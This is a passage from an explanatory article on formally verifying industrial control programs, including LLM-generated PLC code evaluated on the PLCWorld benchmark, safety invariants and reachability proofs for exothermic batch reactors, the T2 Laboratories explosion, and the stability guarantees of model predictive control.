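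A program succeeds if the machine reaches the required state in time and in the right way. The simulator separately records safety violations, such as a forbidden movement or two conflicting commands. To test the benchmark, the team wrote a correct program for every task, plus 542 faulty programs. The correct programs succeeded in all 473 combinations without a violation, and the simulator caught the intended fault in every faulty program.

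Six language models then wrote programs without tools or feedback, making three independent attempts at each task. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall success rate, 62.65%. It succeeded in 83.96% of the easy cases, which involve a single function, and 84.09% of the medium ones, which involve several steps of one job. It succeeded in only 24.51% of the hard cases, where independent jobs share equipment.

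Sharing equipment may not be the only reason for this drop, because the hard tasks also have far more signals. The hard motion tasks average 128 inputs and outputs, compared with nine for the easy ones. GPT-5.5 broke a safety constraint in 65% of the hard motion cases that ran.

Before running a program, PLCWorld checks that it has the required structure, declares its inputs and outputs correctly and uses only supported instructions. Of the GPT-5.5 cases that passed this check, 37.33% failed the task, broke a safety constraint or both. The check doesn't examine what the program does, so this is not a failure rate for formally verified programs.

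The 37.33% also combines unsafe programs with ones that only failed the task. Of the 1,393 accepted cases, 289 failed the task without an observed safety violation. Another 231, or about 17%, involved a violation, and in 16 of those the program still completed the task. A factory that checked only whether the program completed the task would miss these 16.

### Did the verification loops help?

Kim and colleagues also tested their own versions of four generate-and-repair systems, all using GPT-5.5. The direct row in this table is one of the three GPT-5.5 runs, and the token figures come from a subset of 18 tasks:

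| Method | Successful cases | Accepted cases with a failure or violation | Median tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, one attempt | 61.1% | 39.2% | 11,500 |
| AutoPLC | 63.0% | 40.7% | 31,000 |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9% | 44.3% | 48,000 |
| SemaPLC | 55.4% | 45.5% | 524,000 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9% | 48.8% | 73,000 |

None of the four consistently improved results, and the differences in success rate from the direct run could all be due to chance. The extra checking used roughly 3 to 45 times as many tokens.

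This is weak evidence against formal verification, because the proofs rarely finished. Agents4PLC verified its requirements for only 11 of the 100 tasks and ran out of time on 69. Only one of LLM4PLC's plans passed its model checker. Raising the time limit from 120 to 300 seconds did not help LLM4PLC much, since 61 of the 63 timed-out checks that the researchers reran timed out again.

The programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases for the 11 verified tasks, and in 49 of 53 cases for the 14 tasks whose final programs had failed their generated requirements. No program in either group broke a safety constraint. The success rates were nearly identical, so these results don't show that verification helped. The groups are small and contain different tasks, but some of the generated requirements probably had little to do with what the machine needed.

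### The sensor that the model misread

All three failures among the verified cases came from one program, which has to release a workpiece from a gripper onto a receiver. According to the task description, a signal called X22 confirms that the receiver has received the workpiece. The language model's program instead uses X22 as a signal that the receiver is ready, so it waits for X22 before opening the gripper.

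X22 can't become true until the workpiece arrives, and the workpiece can't arrive until the gripper opens. The gripper therefore stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of the three operating conditions.

The generated requirements contained the same misreading. One allowed the gripper to open only if X22 was true, and the program satisfied it. The model checker had no model of the machine, so it let X22 take any value at any time. This can prove that something never happens, but it can't show that the gripper will ever open on the real machine, because the checker includes cases where X22 becomes true before the workpiece has moved.

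The mistake was harmless here because a gripper that never opens can't drop anything. A similar mistake could be dangerous in the tank. Suppose the model mistakes a thermometer in the cooling jacket for the one in the tank. It writes a program that closes the feed when the jacket passes 145 °C, along with a requirement that the program do so. The proof succeeds, and nothing looks wrong in normal operation. In a runaway, the jacket stays cooler than the tank, so the feed closes too late or not at all.

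A model that writes both the program and its requirements can make the same mistake in each, even if it can't see the program when it writes the requirements. In Kim and colleagues' version of Agents4PLC, GPT-5.5 wrote the requirements without access to the plan or the code, but it worked from the same description for both and misread X22 both times. Tu and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in SemaPLC, whose model works out its own test scenarios, so they scored the programs with separate tests.

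The requirements need to come from somewhere else. For the tank, engineers could take them from the cause-and-effect matrix that follows the hazard study, and have someone confirm what each signal measures. A language model could still write the trip logic. It could also draft the requirements, as long as an engineer checks them against the plant's documents and not just the program.

Recordings of a working controller are another independent source of tests. In *Trace2ST* (2026), Claude agents reconstruct a program from its recorded inputs and outputs. Each agent may check its work against the recordings up to three times and is then scored on recordings it couldn't access. The agent's misreadings can't affect such a test, but faults in the original program can. Recordings from a well-run plant would also contain few emergencies, so they would be a poor test of a trip.

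### How far can one trust the PLCWorld results?

Kim and colleagues haven't compared their simulator with measurements from real equipment. It doesn't model contact forces or bending, so it wouldn't detect a gripper crushing a part. The tasks involve machines that move things, so the results can't show how well a model would program a chemical reactor.

The results for the four systems are also less reliable than those for direct generation. The researchers rebuilt Agents4PLC from its paper because the release they used was incomplete, and they left out one component of AutoPLC. Each system had a fixed budget and ran only once on each task. SemaPLC might do better if its designers ran it. The task deadlines mattered less, since doubling them changed the success rates by less than 1.5 percentage points.

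Results for specific models go out of date quickly. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o succeeded in 2.18% of cases, compared with 62.65% for the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. Part of this improvement is in following the format, because only 15% of GPT-4o's cases passed the initial check. Among the cases that passed, the success rate still rose from about 14% to 64%. Stronger models have since come out, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published their PLCWorld results.

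The benchmark also didn't let any system run its program in the simulator and correct it before the final test, so it doesn't show how well a model could do with that feedback. It might help, since SemaPLC found and corrected its low-flow setpoint by running its code. The final test would then need different operating conditions, because the model might otherwise tune its program to the ones it had already seen.

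### AI programming assistants in industry

Companies already use these tools. Tu and colleagues built SemaPLC into KUKA's iiQWorks engineering software and report that AI assistance cut PLC development time by an average of 45% across several internal projects. A typical custom project had previously taken about one person-month. The figure comes from the companies' own project reports, and the paper doesn't explain how the teams measured it. It also covers only development time, so it isn't evidence that the programs were safer. Tu and colleagues still leave final acceptance to tests at the plant and commissioning by engineers.

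Spec2Control turns written descriptions of a process into function block diagrams, using function blocks from the automation company ABB. According to results cited by Kersting and Benndorf, it got 98.6% of connections right across 65 test cases and cut engineering effort by 94–96%. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, a diagram with 50 connections would have about an even chance of being entirely correct. An engineer would still have to check every connection that affects safety.

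Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R sell programming assistants too, but Kersting and Benndorf note that these products lack controlled evaluation datasets. Their own assistant, at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, has four levels of access: giving advice, writing code, compiling it and loading it onto the PLC. An engineer must start each compilation and confirm each deployment, so the model can't change a running machine by itself. The only automatic check they report is compilation, and they haven't yet evaluated the assistant quantitatively.

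They demonstrated the assistant on a machine that sorts coloured metal discs. They gave the model the list of inputs and outputs, the signal names and the existing programs, but they also had to explain where the disc magazines were, which sensor reading meant a magazine was loaded, and which way the conveyor belt ran.

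## Can mathematics rule out a runaway reaction?

To prove that the tank won't overheat even after the feed valve has closed, engineers need equations for the tank itself. The proof can be short when they know the chemistry. But it covers only the reactions in the equations, and some reactors have exploded because of a reaction that nobody had thought to include.

### The reactor's equations

Suppose the tank starts with reactant A, and the operators slowly feed in reactant B, which reacts with A and releases heat. Ubrich, Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Optimization of a Semi-Batch Reaction System under Safety Constraints*, describe such a tank with equations equivalent to these:

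dNa/dt = −rV

dNb/dt = ub − rV

dV/dt = u

ρcV · dT/dt = HrV − UA(T − Tc) − ρcu(T − Tf)

r = k · exp(−E/RT) · (Na/V) · (Nb/V)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Na, Nb | Moles of A and B in the tank |
| V | Volume of the mixture |
| t | Time |
| r | Reaction rate, in moles per litre per second |
| u, b | Flow of the feed, and the concentration of B in it |
| T, Tc, Tf | Temperatures of the tank, the coolant and the feed |
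| ρ, c | Density and heat capacity of the mixture |
| H | Heat released per mole of B that reacts |
| U, A | Heat transfer coefficient and area of the jacket |
| k, E, R | Rate constant, activation energy and gas constant |

The fourth line is the heat balance. Its last term is the heat that the feed absorbs if it is colder than the tank. The equations assume perfect stirring, so they don't describe a tank whose stirrer has stopped.

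### Why the heating accelerates

The exponential in the last line makes the reaction very sensitive to temperature. With an activation energy of 72,500 J/mol, which Ubrich and colleagues use in one example, the reaction goes about 2.1 times as fast at 70 °C as at 60 °C. Cooling increases only linearly, by the same amount for each extra degree of difference between the tank and the coolant. The chemist Nikolai Semenov compared these two curves in 1928 to explain thermal explosions.

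Suppose the coolant is at 50 °C, the jacket removes 1 kW per degree of difference, and the reaction heat doubles every 10 °C:

| Tank temperature | Reaction heat | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 5 kW | 0 kW |
| 60 °C | 10 kW | 10 kW |
| 65 °C | 14.1 kW | 15 kW |
| 70 °C | 20 kW | 20 kW |
| 80 °C | 40 kW | 30 kW |

The tank is in balance at 60 °C and returns there after a small disturbance. From 65 °C it still cools back down. Above 70 °C the reaction releases more heat than the jacket removes, and the gap widens as the tank gets hotter. If the coolant warms by one degree, to 51 °C, the jacket removes 1 kW less at every tank temperature. The reaction then always releases more heat than the jacket removes, so it runs away whatever the starting temperature. A 6% loss of heat transfer, for example from deposits in the jacket, would have the same effect.

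Semenov's comparison explains runaway well, but it doesn't prove that a tank is safe, because it assumes the reactant never runs out. It can overstate the danger, since B may run out in a real tank before the temperature does any harm. It can also understate the danger. *Thermal instability and runaway criteria* (2012) points out that when the equations include the consumption of reactant, the temperature can run away in oscillations even when the heat curves have only one balance point.

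### From accumulation to an invariant

A simpler calculation does bound the temperature. Suppose the tank runs at 60 °C, and each litre would contain 2 moles of B if none had reacted. Each mole releases 100 kJ when it reacts, so complete reaction releases 200 kJ per litre. Warming a litre by 1 °C takes 2 kJ. Without cooling, the temperature would therefore rise by 200 / 2 = 100 °C, to 160 °C. Engineers call this 100 °C increase the adiabatic temperature rise.

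Operators feed B slowly so that most of it reacts as it arrives. The accumulation, X, is the unreacted B in the tank as a share of those 2 moles per litre. If the cooling fails and the feed stops at once, the tank can heat up to:

S = T + 100X

At 60 °C, S is 100 °C with 40% accumulated and 130 °C with 70%. If the mixture starts to decompose at 120 °C, the tank survives a cooling failure in the first case but may explode in the second. *Revisiting Thermal Safety* (Nomen and Sempere, 2022) notes that decomposition can release ten times as much energy as the intended reaction, along with gas that raises the pressure.

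S makes a good safety invariant. When 1% of the 2 moles reacts, 100X falls by 1 °C and T rises by 1 °C, so S doesn't change. Cooling lowers S, and only the feed or a hot jacket can raise it. If the controller closes the feed and shuts off any heating whenever S reaches 120 °C, S stays at or below 120 °C. The tank temperature T does too, because it is never higher than S.

This argument doesn't use the reaction rate, so the proof holds even if an engineer has the rate wrong by a factor of two, as long as the heat of reaction is right. The weak point is X, which the controller must estimate from the amount of B fed and the heat removed by the jacket. If that estimate can be 5 percentage points too low, and S can rise by another 1 °C while the valve closes, the controller must act at an estimated S of 114 °C. At 60 °C, this allows 54% accumulation instead of 60%.

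The 120 °C limit also needs care, because decomposition has no sharp starting temperature. It happens slowly at lower temperatures and speeds up as it releases heat. Nomen and Sempere describe a common convention that sets the limit at the temperature from which an uncooled mixture would take 24 hours to reach its fastest decomposition, which gives people a day to act.

Limiting S need not reduce production much. In simulations by Ubrich and colleagues, the best strategy was to feed B as fast as possible until S reached its limit, then hold S there. In one example, this converted 71% of reactant A in 24 hours, compared with 59% for the best constant feed rate. But the tank then spends much of the batch at the limit, where an error in the heat of reaction matters most.

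A limit on S protects against a sudden loss of cooling, but the jacket must also remove heat fast enough in normal operation. Zhou and Matias (2026), in *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors*, design a controller that cuts the feed when the temperature loop requires more cooling than the plant can supply. In simulations of an industrial polymerisation reactor, the controller finished batches about as quickly as an MPC that keeps adjusting its model. Their local safety analysis covers behaviour near the intended operation but doesn't bound the temperature over a whole batch.

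### A batch recipe as a hybrid automaton

The equations change during a batch as valves open and close. A hybrid automaton describes this with a set of modes, each with its own equations, and conditions for moving between them. For the tank, it could look like this:

| Mode | What happens | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fill | A and the solvent enter | Heat, when the tank reaches its level |
| Heat | A hot jacket warms the tank | Feed, at 60 °C |
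| Feed | B enters and the jacket cools | Hold, when all of B is in; emergency cool, if S reaches its limit or the coolant stops |
| Hold | The remaining B reacts | End of batch, when X is below 2%; emergency cool, if the coolant stops |
| Emergency cool | The feed is shut and any backup coolant runs | None until an operator resets it |

Each mode may need its own temperature limit because the liquid changes between steps. In *Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process*, the largest heat release in the reaction mixture began at about 156 °C. In the quenched mixture from the next step, a release of similar severity began at 101 °C.

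A verifier can sometimes use a clock in place of the heat equations. Kowalewski's *Hybrid Systems in Process Control* describes a batch evaporator that European researchers in the Verification of Hybrid Systems project used as a test case around 2000. If the evaporator's condenser loses its cooling, the controller must turn off the heating before the pressure gets too high. The solution then cools, and it will crystallise and spoil the batch unless a second tank empties in time to receive it. The proposed controller waited five minutes before turning off the heating.

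Kowalewski models the evaporator tank with eight modes. Only one of them needs a continuous variable, because the temperature matters only while the solution is cooling. That mode can use either a temperature equation, with crystallisation between 35 and 30 °C, or a clock, with crystallisation after 6 to 8 units of time. The clock version is much easier to check, but someone must first establish that the bounds of 6 and 8 are correct.

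### Computing every state the tank can reach

Simulation follows one batch at a time. Reachability analysis follows all of them at once, in four steps:

1. **Enclose the starting states.** The tool draws a simple shape, such as a box, around every state in which the tank might start.
2. **Advance the enclosure.** It calculates a new box that contains every state the tank could enter over the next few minutes, under any disturbance the model allows.
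3. **Handle mode switches.** If part of the box meets a condition for changing mode, the tool carries that part into the new mode and continues there with the new equations.
4. **Test for danger.** If a box overlaps the unsafe states, the tool raises an alarm. If the new boxes eventually all lie inside old ones and none overlaps the unsafe states, the tank is safe for all time.

Suppose the cooling fails when the tank is between 58 and 62 °C and X is between 35% and 45%. The feed closes immediately. At 60 °C, 1% of the remaining B reacts each minute, and this rate doubles with every 10 °C rise.

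For a five-minute step, the tool might try 70 °C as an upper limit on the tank's temperature. With that limit, the temperature rises by at most 100 × 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9 °C a minute, so it reaches at most 66.5 °C, which confirms the limit. Similar calculations for the other edges give a new box from 59 to 66.5 °C, with X between 31% and 44%.

This box is correct but too big. One corner is a tank at 66.5 °C with 44% of B unreacted, which makes S 110.5 °C. The tank can never be in that corner, because S starts no higher than 107 °C and can't rise. The box includes the corner because it limits temperature and unreacted B separately, but a hotter tank must have used up more of its reactant. The excess grows with each step. However short the steps are, the top edge of the box passes 120 °C in under 40 minutes, and the tool raises an alarm even though the tank could never have exceeded 107 °C.

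Over-approximation causes false alarms, but a sound tool never misses a danger that is in the model. In this example, the false alarm is easy to remove: if the tool tracks T and S instead of T and X, the boxes stay below 107 °C. For systems without a quantity like S, researchers use shapes that can tilt or curve to follow the links between variables, as in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026).

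Over-approximation can also make an endless calculation finish. Kowalewski describes a toy system with two modes, in which the exact set of states grows at every switch, each time by half as much as the time before. The value of one variable at the moment of switching starts between 0 and 25 and approaches 33⅓ but never reaches it, so an exact tool runs forever. If the tool instead starts with the range from 0 to 50, one full cycle leads to values between 25 and 37.5. Because these all lie within the starting range, the proof is complete. No algorithm can settle every question of this kind exactly, even when all the variables change at constant rates.

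### Proofs without trajectories

A barrier certificate avoids the step-by-step calculation. It is a function h of the tank's state that meets three conditions:

- h is zero or negative in every starting state.
- h is positive in every unsafe state.
- h never increases while it is zero or positive.

A tank that starts with h at or below zero can then never become unsafe, because h would first have to rise above zero.

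For the tank, h = S − 120 works. Before the feed opens, there is no B in the tank and S equals the temperature, so h is well below zero. Any tank above 120 °C has S above 120 °C, so h is positive. Once S reaches 120 °C, the controller has closed the feed and turned off the heating, so h can't increase. The accumulation limit is therefore a barrier certificate, and checking it takes a few lines of algebra. The states with S at or below 120 °C could also be the set R in a Simplex design whose backup is to close the feed and turn off the heating.

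Finding h is the difficult part. Conservation of energy supplies it here, but a reactor with several reactions, boiling solvent and a changing heat transfer rate may have no obvious candidate. A computer can search a set of functions, such as all polynomials up to a certain degree. If the search finds nothing, the reactor may still be safe.

### How large a plant can these methods handle?

The computation required for reachability analysis can grow exponentially with the number of continuous variables. If a tool divides each variable's range into 100 parts, two variables give 10,000 cells and 17 variables give 10³⁴. Using better shapes to represent the reachable states avoids this grid but doesn't entirely remove the problem.

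Dimitriadis et al. (1997), in *Modeling and Safety Verification of Discrete Continuous Processing Systems*, search for the events that take a plant furthest into its unsafe states, instead of enclosing all its possible behaviour. They write the plant, its controller and the possible disturbances as one optimisation problem, with whole-number variables for things like valve positions. They solve several small examples and one industrial-scale case. According to Kowalewski, the size of the problem grows with the number of time steps multiplied by the number of equations. A plant described by 17 equations would need 17,000 equations to cover 1,000 one-second steps.

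If the optimiser finds the true worst case and it is safe, that amounts to a proof that the modelled reaction is safe at those time steps. With reactor equations, however, an optimiser can easily stop at a case that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall.

In *Optimization-Based Safety Analysis of an Industrial-Scale Evaporation System with Hybrid Dynamics*, Völker, Sonntag and colleagues (2007) analysed part of a real evaporation plant. Their model was too large for the rigorous methods of the time, with 4 variables governed by differential equations and 13 by algebraic ones. They assumed that two faults, such as a stuck valve and a blocked pipe, occur within the first five minutes. They ran 72 optimisations to test each of the 18 possible pairs of faults against four limits.

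One pair of faults, a blocked vapour pipe and a steam valve stuck open, took the plant to its critical pressure of 5 bar. A HAZOP that considers one deviation at a time could miss this combination. The team then used the plant's equations to rule out many cases and solved another 164 optimisation problems, which confirmed the result. They proved a few properties by algebra, all for the simpler mode in which the liquid isn't evaporating. They have good evidence for the rest, but no proof. An evaporator is also an easier case than a reactor in one respect, because it has no heat-releasing reaction that could accelerate.

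Kowalewski found hardly any industrial use of these methods. Building the models took too much work, the tools were too slow, and few process engineers knew the methods existed. His survey is more than twenty years old, and computers and algorithms have improved greatly since. The modelling work has probably changed least, because someone still has to measure how the chemicals behave.

Recent research concentrates on plants with neural controllers. The verifier has to bound the network's commands for every state in the box, then advance the box under all of those commands. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using one such verifier in control. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) covers controllers that use an inexact estimate of the state, which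 in the tank would mean an error in X. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) combines boxes with controllers built around barrier functions. These methods are general, so a team applying one to a reactor would still have to supply a model of the chemistry.

### Which model would have exposed the hazard at T2?

On 19 December 2007 a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive. The explosion killed four people and injured 32, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The operators had loaded sodium, an organic reactant and a solvent called diglyme, and heated the mixture to start the reaction. They normally turned on the cooling at about 182 °C, but that day the cooling failed.

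The Board's laboratory tests revealed two reactions. The intended one heated the mixture, and above about 199 °C the sodium began to react with the solvent. This second reaction raised the temperature by up to 1,300 °C a minute and burst the test cells.

A model with only the intended reaction and working cooling would have shown nothing wrong. Adding a cooling failure to the model would probably have been enough to stop the project. T2 loaded all the reactants at the start, so accumulation began at 100% and there was no feed valve to close. From the temperature at which cooling was due to start, a further rise of 17 °C would set off the second reaction. In the 60 °C example, 17% accumulation would cause a rise of that size.

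T2's owners probably didn't know about the second reaction, but they could have found a problem without knowing about it. Their laboratory tests had never gone above 193 °C. If the specification had required the reactor to stay within the tested range even without cooling, they could not have proved that the process met it. They would then have had to test at higher temperatures or change the process.

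The heat balance would also have shown that the reaction was harder to cool at production scale. T2 developed the recipe in a one-litre glass reactor, which needed occasional heating and no cooling. The production reactor held about 9,300 litres. If the two had the same shape, the larger one had about 1/21 as much surface per litre through which to lose heat. Three of the first ten production batches heated up unexpectedly, and T2 later made its batches a third larger without any recorded analysis of the hazards.

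A model with both reactions reproduces the accident. *Kinetic Modeling of the Reactions Involved in the T2 Explosion* (Willey, Cutlip and Fogler, 2011) fits one to the Board's test data. In a teaching version, *T2 Laboratories Explosion* (2021), students can switch off the cooling. One exercise assumes that the solvent starts to decompose at 490 K (about 217 °C), which is 18 °C above the Board's figure. That assumption is fine for teaching, but in a proof based on it, a cooling failure that ended at 210 °C would count as safe, even though the solvent could already be reacting.

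Even that model might not be enough to design the protection. The Board calculated that a pressure relief disk set at 75 psi instead of 400 would probably have prevented the explosion, because reactant and solvent would have boiled off during the first reaction and carried heat away. An engineer needs equations for boiling and pressure, as well as for heat, to find this.

Chemists also use a cruder rule to protect against what they don't know. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* cites a rule of thumb of keeping batch reactors at least 100 °C below the temperature at which a known heat release begins. This would have limited T2 to about 100 °C, barely enough to melt the sodium, so the process could not have run as designed. The 60 °C example also breaks the rule. But the rule works only if someone has found the heat release, and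 nobody at T2 had. The Board found it using samples of about 50 grams.

Nomen and Sempere cite two older studies that attribute 31% and 34% of runaways to ignorance of what was happening in the reactor. A more recent example is the reactor explosion that killed two workers at a food-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2024. The company had not recognised the danger of a runaway, according to Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Runaway Reaction Likely Caused Fatal Explosion at Food Color Plant in Ky* (2025) reported that, in tests after the explosion, the ingredients could react out of control even within the reactor's normal range of temperature and pressure, so a proof that the controller kept the reactor within that range would not have protected anyone.

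## What do the guarantees of model predictive control cover?

The proofs about the reactor so far concern simple rules, such as closing the feed when too much unreacted material has built up. Model predictive control (MPC) instead calculates a new plan at every step. Control theorists have proved that some versions of MPC never break their limits as long as the model's errors stay within a known bound, but the MPC products that refineries buy have mostly lacked such proofs.

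### Why refineries wanted it

Engineers at Shell Oil first used their own form of MPC in 1973, according to *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003). The optimal-control theory of the 1960s worked well in aerospace but had little effect on refineries. It generally ignored limits on valves, temperatures and pressures, but a refinery unit is often most profitable when it runs at the point where several of those limits meet.

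Steadier control makes money mainly by letting operators move the set point closer to a limit. If a temperature has to stay below 122 °C and swings by 3 °C, the set point can be at most 119 °C, but reducing the swings to 1 °C lets operators raise it to 121 °C. One of the first applications, on a refinery column, earned $150,000 a year by increasing the flow of a lighter product.

The earliest versions of model predictive control handled limits in a makeshift way. In 1983 Shell engineers described a version that wrote the limits directly into the optimisation problem, and later products built on this.

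### The optimisation problem

Suppose the MPC has to keep the stirred tank in its normal range of 118–122 °C. Extra cooling can lower the temperature by at most 0.3 °C per step, and reduced cooling can raise it by at most 0.3 °C. At each step, the controller chooses u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1) to minimise

the sum of q·x(i)² + r·u(i)² for i = 0 to N−1, plus p·x(N)²

subject to:

x(0) = measured temperature − 120

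x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i))

−2 ≤ x(i) ≤ 2

−0.3 ≤ u(i) ≤ 0.3

x(N) lies in the terminal set

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x(i) | Predicted temperature i steps from now, minus 120 °C |
| u(i) | Planned extra cooling at step i, measured by the drop in temperature it causes |
| N | Horizon: the number of steps in the plan |
| f | Model of the tank |
| q, r | Penalties for being away from 120 °C and for changing the cooling |
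| p | Penalty for being away from 120 °C at the end of the plan |
| Terminal set | The range in which the plan has to end |

A hotter tank reacts faster, so suppose any deviation from 120 °C grows by a fifth per step under normal cooling. The model is then f(x, u) = 1.2x − u. The controller applies only u(0) before solving the problem again. A variant called economic MPC minimises production costs, or maximises profit, instead of minimising the distance from a set point.

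### Why the plan needs a safe ending

Without a terminal set, the controller may find a plan that meets every limit now but have none a few steps later. Once the tank is above 121.5 °C, the jacket cannot stop the temperature from rising. Suppose the tank is at 121.6 °C, so x is 1.6. Over the next step the deviation grows by 0.32 °C, but the jacket can remove only 0.3 °C. Even at full cooling, the temperature keeps rising and passes 122 °C on the ninth step. A controller with a five-step horizon still finds a plan that meets every limit, ending at about 121.75 °C, but four steps later no such plan exists.

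Engineers can prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, where a simple backup rule, called the terminal controller, is known to work. For the tank, the terminal set could be 119–121 °C, with the rule u = 0.3x. Within this range, x is at most 1 °C in either direction, so the rule never applies more than 0.3 °C of cooling or heating. The next deviation is 1.2x − 0.3x = 0.9x, which is smaller than the last, so the tank stays in the terminal set.

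This is enough to prove recursive feasibility, which means that if the controller can solve its problem now, it can solve it at every later step:

1. **Start with a plan that works.** The actions u(0) to u(N−1) take the tank through x(1) to x(N) within all the limits. The controller applies u(0), and if the model is exact, the tank moves to x(1).
2. **Shift the plan.** The remaining actions, u(1) to u(N−1), still take the tank from x(1) to x(N) within the limits.
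3. **Append the terminal controller's action.** This is 0.3·x(N). Because x(N) is in the terminal set, the action is within the cooling limits.
4. **Check the new ending.** The last deviation is now 0.9·x(N), which is also in the terminal set.

The new problem therefore has at least one admissible plan, and the same argument applies at the next step. For example, if a three-step plan applies full cooling from 121.2 °C, the predicted temperatures are 121.14, 121.07 and 120.98 °C. After the first step, the controller can keep the other two actions and add a third, cooling of 0.29 °C, which would take the tank to 120.88 °C. The optimiser will probably find a better plan, but if it runs out of time, the controller can use the shifted one.

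The shifted plan also shows that the temperature returns to 120 °C. With q = r = 1 and p = 6, its cost is lower than the previous plan's by at least x(0)² + u(0)². The cost of the best plan therefore keeps falling until the deviation disappears. Control theorists call a function that falls like this a Lyapunov function and use one in most proofs of stability. The argument doesn't carry over directly to economic MPC, because its cost may be lowest away from the set point.

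The proof does not cover a tank that starts in a state from which no admissible plan exists. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (Dennstädt, 2026) treats the existence of a first plan as a separate requirement, called initial feasibility. With a five-step horizon, the example tank can start at up to 121.3 °C. A ten-step horizon raises this limit to 121.4 °C, but no horizon can raise it past 121.5 °C.

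Finding a terminal set is easy for one linear equation but can be hard for a real reactor. Batch processes can sometimes do without one by always planning to the end of the batch. The shifted plan then just gets shorter, and the tank only has to be safe to leave when the batch is over. Dennstädt's own method, funnel MPC, also needs no terminal set. It penalises plans that let the error approach a boundary, which can change over time, and a second version adds feedback that needs no model. Dennstädt derives how much control effort the method may need, and an engineer would have to check that the jacket can supply it.

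### Allowing for errors in the model

The proof above assumes that the tank behaves exactly as the model predicts. Robust MPC instead allows for a disturbance of limited size at every step. It plans within tighter limits so that the real temperature stays within the original ones.

In a calmer tank, a deviation would neither grow nor shrink under normal cooling. If the disturbance is at most 0.2 °C a step and nothing corrects the resulting error, the error could reach 2.0 °C after ten steps. A ten-step plan would then have to end at exactly 120 °C, because the possible error is as large as the ±2 °C limit.

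Now suppose the controller also corrects the difference between the real and the planned temperature, removing half of it at each step. The largest possible errors are:

| Steps ahead | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 °C | 0.20 °C |
| 2 | 0.40 °C | 0.30 °C |
| 3 | 0.60 °C | 0.35 °C |
| 5 | 1.00 °C | 0.39 °C |
| 10 | 2.00 °C | 0.40 °C |

The corrected error never exceeds 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 °C, so the plan can use ±1.6 °C over a horizon of any length. The proof by shifting then applies to the planned temperature, which follows the model exactly, and the real temperature stays within 0.4 °C of it.

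The correction also uses cooling. Removing half of a 0.4 °C error takes 0.2 °C of the available 0.3 °C, leaving 0.1 °C for the plan. In the first tank, where deviations grow by a fifth, halving the error takes 0.28 °C and leaves 0.02 °C. The plan could then recover from a deviation of at most 0.1 °C. Even the best linear correction leaves the plan only 0.06 °C of cooling. A reactor close to runaway may therefore need a bigger cooling jacket or a steadier coolant supply before anyone can prove much about its controller.

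Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use a scheme without such a correction as the basis for a neural copy of an MPC. If an error can grow by a factor L in one step and the disturbance is at most d, their limit on the error after n steps is:

d · (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

For the first tank, L is 1.2 and d is 0.2. The bound is 1.99 °C after six steps and 2.58 °C after seven, so the plan cannot be longer than six or seven steps. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the tightening can grow with the horizon and may, in extreme cases, leave the problem without a solution. Their guarantee also requires a terminal controller that can bring the tank back into the terminal set from slightly outside it, in case a disturbance pushes the end of the plan out of the set.

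All of this depends on the disturbance staying within 0.2 °C. If deposits in the jacket raise it to 0.25 °C, the corrected error can reach 0.5 °C. A plan that goes to 121.6 °C could then take the real tank to 122.1 °C.

### What the commercial products do

Qin and Badgwell surveyed eight vendors about their products in 1999 and counted more than 4,600 applications. About two-thirds of those the vendors classified by industry were in refining. The product details are out of date, but the survey is useful because it covers each product's mathematics as well as its use.

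None of the products fully used the theory that guarantees stability. One, DMC-plus, came fairly close to having a terminal set. It heavily penalized plans that ended away from the target, and turned itself off if the plan still ended too far away. Turning off is sensible, but it leaves the operators and the PID loops to control a plant that the MPC could not plan for.

Most of the models were linear and were fitted to data from tests on the plant. Engineers moved each valve or set point 8 to 15 times, in tests that could run day and night for 5 to 15 days. Such a model can't be relied on outside the range of the test, and nobody would run a test that takes a reactor to the edge of runaway.

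Most model-fitting software also estimated the models' uncertainty, but only Honeywell's controller used the estimate in its design. The other vendors' engineers changed the model in simulations to see whether the controller still worked. Engineers also had no good way to tell whether a model had deteriorated since the controller went into service, and the products generally didn't detect sensor drift within the normal range.

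The products treated limits on valves as hard, because a valve can't open more than fully. They usually treated limits on temperatures and other outputs as soft, so the optimiser could break them for a penalty. For the tank, the upper limit would become x(i) ≤ 2 + s(i), with a large penalty on s(i)².

If an unexpected disturbance pushes the tank over its limit, to 122.1 °C, a controller with a hard limit has no admissible plan for bringing it back. A controller with a soft limit can still calculate the best way back, but it no longer guarantees that the limit will hold. A squared penalty is also almost zero for a tiny violation, so the optimiser may allow one that it could have avoided. Some products instead ranked the limits and dropped the least important ones first.

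According to Qin and Badgwell, practitioners didn't see stability as a serious problem. They wanted to know which variables to control, when a model was good enough to stop testing, and why a controller was performing badly. Their priorities are understandable in a refinery, where many units are stable without MPC and a separate shutdown system handles the dangerous cases, but less so for a reactor that can run away.

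### Putting safety into the controller

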